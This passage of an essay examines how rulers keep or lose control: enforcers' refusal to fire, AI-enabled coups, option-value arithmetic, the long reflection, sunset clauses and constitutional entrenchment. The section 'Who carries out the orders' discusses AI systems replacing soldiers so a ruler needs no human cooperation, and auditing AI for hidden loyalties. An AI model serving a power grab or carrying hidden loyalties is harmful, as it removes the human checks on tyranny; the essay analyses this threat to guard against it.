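There are good reasons to doubt that the protests were decisive, even though people seemed to have corrected a government that watched them more closely than almost any other. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, two weeks before the protests began. Omicron was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and local governments were struggling to pay for the tests. The protests may have affected the timing of the reversal more than the decision itself, but nobody outside the leadership knows. Anastasopoulos and Lian see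 the reversal as a sign of how unstable such control is, with a long tightening followed by a sudden release, although they also mention economic and administrative strain.

Whatever the cause, the correction was late. The government had seen strong signs that the policy was failing since at least the spring, when Shanghai residents complained of hunger during a two-month lockdown. China reopened in winter, when many old people hadn't had a booster, and several outside estimates put the deaths in the following wave at over a million. After the protests, the police tracked down and detained some of the protesters. Surveillance didn't prevent the protests, but it helped the government stop them from growing into a lasting movement.

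### Who carries out the orders

A ruler who knows whom to arrest still needs people to make the arrests. In February 1917, Kuran notes, most observers thought the Tsar was safe because they believed the army was loyal. Soldiers in Petrograd then refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them. In Leipzig in October 1989, the authorities had assembled police, militia and troops, but nobody gave the order to attack. Romania's army fired on protesters that December, then changed sides.

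A ruler can't be sure in advance which of these will happen, because soldiers falsify their preferences too. Each may obey mainly because he expects the others to. If an order to fire has to pass through five people, and each has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out his part, the order succeeds only about 59 per cent of the time. Such odds give a ruler a reason to make concessions before giving the order, even if he cares nothing for the protesters.

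A regime whose surveillance fails to predict or deter an uprising can still survive if enough people obey orders to shoot, as Iran's did in January 2026. AI cameras had failed to make women comply with the dress code, and they didn't keep millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

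AI could make obedience more certain in two ways. Rulers can use it to monitor their own agents, and Feldstein, who studies digital repression, lists help in keeping those agents loyal among AI's main advantages for autocrats. Rulers could also use it to replace them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize or keep power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials could remove this need. Thousands of robots running the same program would all obey or all refuse, and their owner could test beforehand which they would do.

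Automating enforcement would matter more than any improvement in prediction. A ruler with a fully automated police force could misjudge public opinion completely, face a crowd of millions and still disperse it. The crowd would be a clear sign of his error, but he could ignore it because it would no longer threaten his power. The permanent institutions that AGI might run also depend on automated enforcement.

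Governments are still far from that point. China's undisclosed spending on domestic security in 2019 was about 1,332 billion yuan, according to a Taiwanese estimate that Law cites, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. Much of that money pays people, who may refuse an order or quit if the government can't pay them. But the Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition were already hiring fewer officers, and a government may only need to replace the people most likely to refuse, such as those who would have to fire on a crowd.

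Automated forces would still need engineers and suppliers who could refuse to cooperate, though a few hundred engineers are much easier to watch and reward than an army. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, much as soldiers can disobey orders. A ruler who could order the systems retrained would soon remove that refusal, so their report also recommends that no small group should control the systems and that independent auditors should check them for hidden loyalties.

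## How much is it worth to keep options open?

A society that loses the power to change course is worse off only if it would later have had a reason to use that power. Economists measure such losses by *option value*, the expected gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. The concept comes from two 1974 papers on environmental decisions, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. In the standard case, a government that preserves a tract of wild land can still develop it later, but a government that develops the land can't get the wilderness back.

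### Waiting to find out

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, and the choice will be permanent. Policy A has an even chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Policy B is certain to be worth 60. A is worth only 50 on average, so a government that chooses now should take B and get 60. If it can first find out whether A works, it will choose A half the time and B the other half, which gives an average of 80, so waiting is worth 20.

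Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of the two policies and $E$ is the expected value, it becomes

$$\text{option value} = E[\max(V_A, V_B)] - \max(E[V_A],\,E[V_B])$$

The first term is the value the government expects if it learns and then chooses, and the second is the value it expects if it chooses by the averages. The difference is never negative, for the same reason that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision in Good's theorem. This holds whether or not the government dislikes risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used averages as if nobody would learn anything later.

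He also shows that this option value is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment, which financial economists compare to the right to buy a share later at a price agreed today. Postponing helps only if the investor will learn more in the meantime, and new information is useful only before they commit. Under OECD guidance, option value accordingly requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

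Delay can be the best choice even when it has a cost, which could be up to 20 in the example. The theory is less settled for choices of degree, such as how large a factory to build. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that a firm that expects to learn its product's price after building may want a larger factory than one that expects to learn nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that a large first step sometimes leaves the most choice, and that the remaining exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Keeping options open may therefore take a lot of work, as when a country stores the seeds of thousands of crops it may never need.

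### How confidence changes the value of waiting

If the government gives A a probability $p$ of working, the option value of waiting is $40p$ when $p$ is below 0.6 and $60(1-p)$ when it is above. The option value is highest, at 24, when $p$ is 0.6 and the two policies look equally good. When $p$ is 0.95, fixing A is worth 95 and waiting is worth 98, so the option value is only 3.

A fall like this is no loss if the confidence is justified, because a society that closes a question after learning the answer has used its option. Suppose a pilot study moves the government's confidence from 50 per cent to either 95 or 5 per cent, with equal odds. Choosing straight after the study yields 77.5 on average, compared with 60 for choosing before it. The study has provided 17.5 of the original 20, and further waiting would add the other 2.5.

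But the 95 per cent might come from officials who tell the government what it wants to hear, while the true odds are still even. Fixing A is then worth 50 and waiting is worth 80. Keeping the option open is still worth 30, but false certainty makes the government think it is worth only 3. If waiting costs 5, the government will fix A and believe it has saved 2.

If nothing can be learned, waiting is worth nothing, because the government will choose B later for the same reason it would choose B now. Waiting can also be worth nothing when the evidence is still better than chance. Suppose the evidence about A is right with probability $r$, whether or not A works. For $r$ above 0.6, waiting is worth $50r - 30$. It is worth 10 if the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, but nothing at 60 per cent, because even a favourable result would then make A look no better than B. A country could therefore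 keep every legal power to change course and gain nothing from it, because its statistics and newspapers had become too unreliable to act on.

The basic model also assumes that people learn simply because time passes, but an employer who never hires low scorers can wait for decades without learning how they would have done. A government that keeps B in place may learn just as little about A. It would do better to try A in a way it can undo. If a trial takes up the first tenth of the policy's life, the government expects 5 from A during the trial, which is 1 less than B would provide. It expects 72 from the remaining nine-tenths, which are worth 90 if A succeeds and 54 if A fails and the government returns to B. The total is 77, compared with 60 from keeping B throughout.

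### The long reflection

Some philosophers have applied this reasoning to the whole future of humanity. *What is existential security* describes Toby Ord's proposal that humanity first make the risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low, then pause for a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future is best. Only afterwards would it try to bring that future about. The Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that the pause might last tens of thousands of years and come before any attempt to spread to the stars.

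MacAskill defended the same idea in *What We Owe The Future*. Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* reports his view that we should leave possibilities open for later generations because they will probably have greater insight than we do, just as we have more than people in the past did. In the example, they are more likely than we are to know whether A works.

MacAskill has since adopted a more general aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that society should first aim for a halfway stage from which it is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will give her more choices. MacAskill rejects designing an ideal society, because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also doubts that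 fixing urgent problems one at a time, as Popper advised, is enough. That approach doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make wiser decisions.

His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and a wide variety of futures still open to it. He no longer assumes that reflection has to take a long time, because AI systems much more capable than people might do centuries of thinking in a short time.

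According to a footnote in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Forethought's newsletter version of the essay, a society meets the aim if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Keeping options open is only a means to this. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society permanently fixed on a future worth 60 qualifies, while one with every option open but only a 40 per cent chance of reaching 100, and otherwise nothing, does not, because its expected value is 40.

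### Later decision-makers may choose badly

Fisher's option value is never negative because the same person waits and then chooses. Over centuries, the people who choose will be different from those who waited. Suppose the later government makes the better choice with probability $s$, whether A works or not. Waiting then gives $30 + 50s$, which is more than the 60 from fixing B at the start only if $s$ is above 0.6. If the later government is right only half the time, waiting gives 55, so fixing B would have been better.

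*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a sharper version of this objection. It disputes the argument that humanity should survive for now even if its future might be bad, because people can always shut civilisation down later but can't bring it back. It argues that people living in a very bad future are unlikely to have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully. It also quotes an essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, which warns that indifferent or malicious agents would make worse decisions about settling space than people could make today.

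The objection matters most if judgement tends to be poor when outcomes are bad. Suppose later rulers always adopt A if it works, but often adopt it out of pride even if it doesn't. Waiting is then worse than committing to B now, unless they reject a failing A at least a third of the time.

But the people alive now may be poor judges too. If the alternative to waiting is a falsely certain government fixing A today, for an expected value of 50, even rather incompetent successors would do better. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes as saying that people give the argument far too much weight, still allows option value some role. The objection gives the present generation a reason to care who makes the later decisions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, puts preventing autocracy first among its ways to keep options open.

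Reflection might also make people's values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether today's values might be partly luck, in which case another thousand years of change could undo the progress so far. MacAskill answered that moral change isn't simply random, because good arguments influence it, though only weakly. A long reflection is meant to give those arguments more time to change values. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. If he is right, centuries of debate might produce evidence no better than the 60 per cent kind, and waiting for it would be worthless.

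### Some options are catastrophic

An extra option can't hurt a single sensible person, who can ignore it, but a dangerous option can hurt a world of separate governments, because only one of them has to use it. If each of 200 countries independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of taking some irreversible step, the chance that at least one will do so is 18 per cent within a year and 86 per cent within ten.

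Keeping humanity's options open can therefore mean taking options away from its members. The vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme case. Space settlement is a milder one, since the first country or company to claim resources beyond the solar system might decide for everyone how space is settled. MacAskill suggests that new laws and treaties could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks this restriction might meet little resistance today, when hardly anyone expects to need the right it limits.

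Restrictions can also be agreed in advance and take effect only when they are needed. MacAskill mentions limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once the space economy had grown to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Such a limit, like a law that takes effect in twenty years, should be easier to agree on while nobody knows who will lose by it, though the eventual losers might still break it.

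### Waiting has costs

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord considers one way that delay causes loss. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies that humanity might one day have visited move out of reach every year. He puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so 10,000 years of reflection would mean losing about two parts in a million. Almost any improvement in the final decision would be worth more than that.

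A catastrophe during the wait is a much greater danger. Suppose fixing a policy now would make the world safe, while waiting would leave it exposed to disasters that would destroy everything. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving the wait is above 75 per cent, because three-quarters of 80 is 60. At Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk per century, the wait could last at most about 158 years. Reflecting for 10,000 years would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 35,000. This is a good reason for Ord to put safety before reflection.

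However, the two stages may be hard to separate. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the argument that it may make no sense to divide humanity's strategy into two stages and give one precedence. People trying to reduce risk will have to make decisions about AI and world government before any reflection begins, and some of those decisions may be permanent.

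Waiting would also harm people alive today. Roughly 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If slowing AI down delayed important cures by ten years, the cures would come too late for hundreds of millions of people. Waiting could still be right if the decision affected vastly more people in the future, but those who died in the meantime would not benefit from what was learned.

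A country may also be unable to wait alone. If the United States slows its AI development, China might speed up, and whichever country goes ahead decides for both. MacAskill thinks this problem is smaller than it looks. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power, so both governments would probably prefer a slower pace. Each would also find it hard to hide a sudden acceleration from the other's spies, and the other could respond. He thinks giving one country or one international project a large lead could also gain time, because the leader could use it to proceed more cautiously. But he warns that this could create a single extremely powerful organisation and make autocracy more likely, so it might close off more options than the extra time kept open.

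### Commitments that protect later choice

An irreversible commitment doesn't always reduce what people can choose later. Suppose that while the government waits to find out about A, there is a one-in-four chance that it will silence the researchers studying the policy. If it did, nobody would learn anything, so this risk lowers the expected value of waiting from 80 to 75. A constitutional right to publish that the government couldn't remove would be worth up to 5. It would remove the government's option to silence the researchers, but protect the more valuable option of acting on what they find.

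An article in Prospect on the risk that a society's values become fixed recommends commitments to "meta-values" such as moral exploration and open debate, which don't settle any particular moral question. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that values are not enough. It argues that people who want a culture to stay adaptable should think about the practices and institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, and accuses MacAskill of neglecting them. The members of a society may sincerely value debate but still not hear the other side if one party owns all the newspapers.

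Even so, no commitment protects every later choice. A right to private property makes it harder for a government to ruin its critics by seizing their houses, but also harder for voters to redistribute land. Someone has to judge which later choices matter more, and may judge wrongly. Permanent rights are therefore easiest to justify when they help people detect and correct mistakes of any kind, as freedom of speech and fair elections do.

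### Laws that expire

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about that time, and he thought the living shouldn't have to obey the dead. Madison replied that a constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age. He also feared that people might fail to agree on a new one and be left without a government.

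A sunset clause applies Jefferson's rule to a single law. The law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so inaction ends it. Suppose a bad law is reviewed every 20 years and has an 80 per cent chance of passing each review. It has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five reviews. Without reviews, it might last until someone bothered to repeal it.

MacAskill proposes such clauses for all major new laws and institutions, because AGI might make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely. The deadline could be set by an amount of computation instead of a number of years, since a great deal could happen in 20 years if AI systems were doing most of the thinking. His example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started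 in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary arrangement helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated at first.

Expiry dates are much less useful against people who control the renewal. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The Act was due to expire in April 1937, but it gave the cabinet the means to get rid of everyone who might have let it lapse. By then parliament contained only Hitler's supporters, who renewed the Act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

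The same problem could arise with more benign decisions. MacAskill thinks explicitly temporary commitments are especially suitable for deciding what rights to give AI systems, because nobody yet knows the right answer. But a temporary decision is easy to reverse only if it doesn't greatly change who makes the next one. If a country gave millions of AI systems the vote for 20 years, those systems could vote on whether to keep it.

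### Rules for changing the rules

Constitutions usually last longer than sunset clauses would allow, and are corrected by amendment. Amending them has to be hard enough that a temporary majority can't abolish elections, but easy enough that people can fix mistakes. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, which makes a bad compromise as hard to remove as a good right. Any 13 of the 50 states can block an amendment, and the 13 least populous have less than 5 per cent of the country's population.

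Some constitutional clauses are protected even from amendment. The framers of the American constitution protected the slave trade this way, but only until 1808, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it could. They also protected each state's equal vote in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent, and set no expiry date. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Because the slave trade clause expired, later legislators could correct the worse of the two compromises, at least partly, without first having to overturn the clause.

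Germany's 1949 constitution makes some principles permanent to protect people's ability to choose later. After the experience of 1933, its drafters forbade any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. Yet under its last article, the constitution ends if the German people freely adopt another. Germans would then need to decide what counts as a free decision, and no clause can settle that in advance for every case.

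Protecting openness forever would itself be a lock-in. An institution that permanently prevented dictatorship would greatly reduce the range of likely futures, even if almost everyone welcomed it. It would also have to fix a definition of openness, and the people who wrote it could be wrong about, for example, whether AI systems should be among those who get to choose. This is the practical difficulty behind MacAskill's lock-in paradox.

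A reader of the viatopia essay asked whether society should remain provisional forever, never settling on a final answer. In the example, never adopting either policy would be wasteful, because an option that nobody ever uses is worth nothing. But a government that finds that A works can adopt it and keep the power to drop it. It then gets the full 100, and making A permanent adds nothing unless permanence has its own benefit, such as stopping a would-be dictator from replacing A.

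That exception is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep everything open. If a right to free elections came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95 per cent chance of passing each time, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving two centuries. A generation that let it lapse might leave later ones with no peaceful way to bring it back. Making the right permanent would remove that danger but would also preserve any mistake in its definition of an election.
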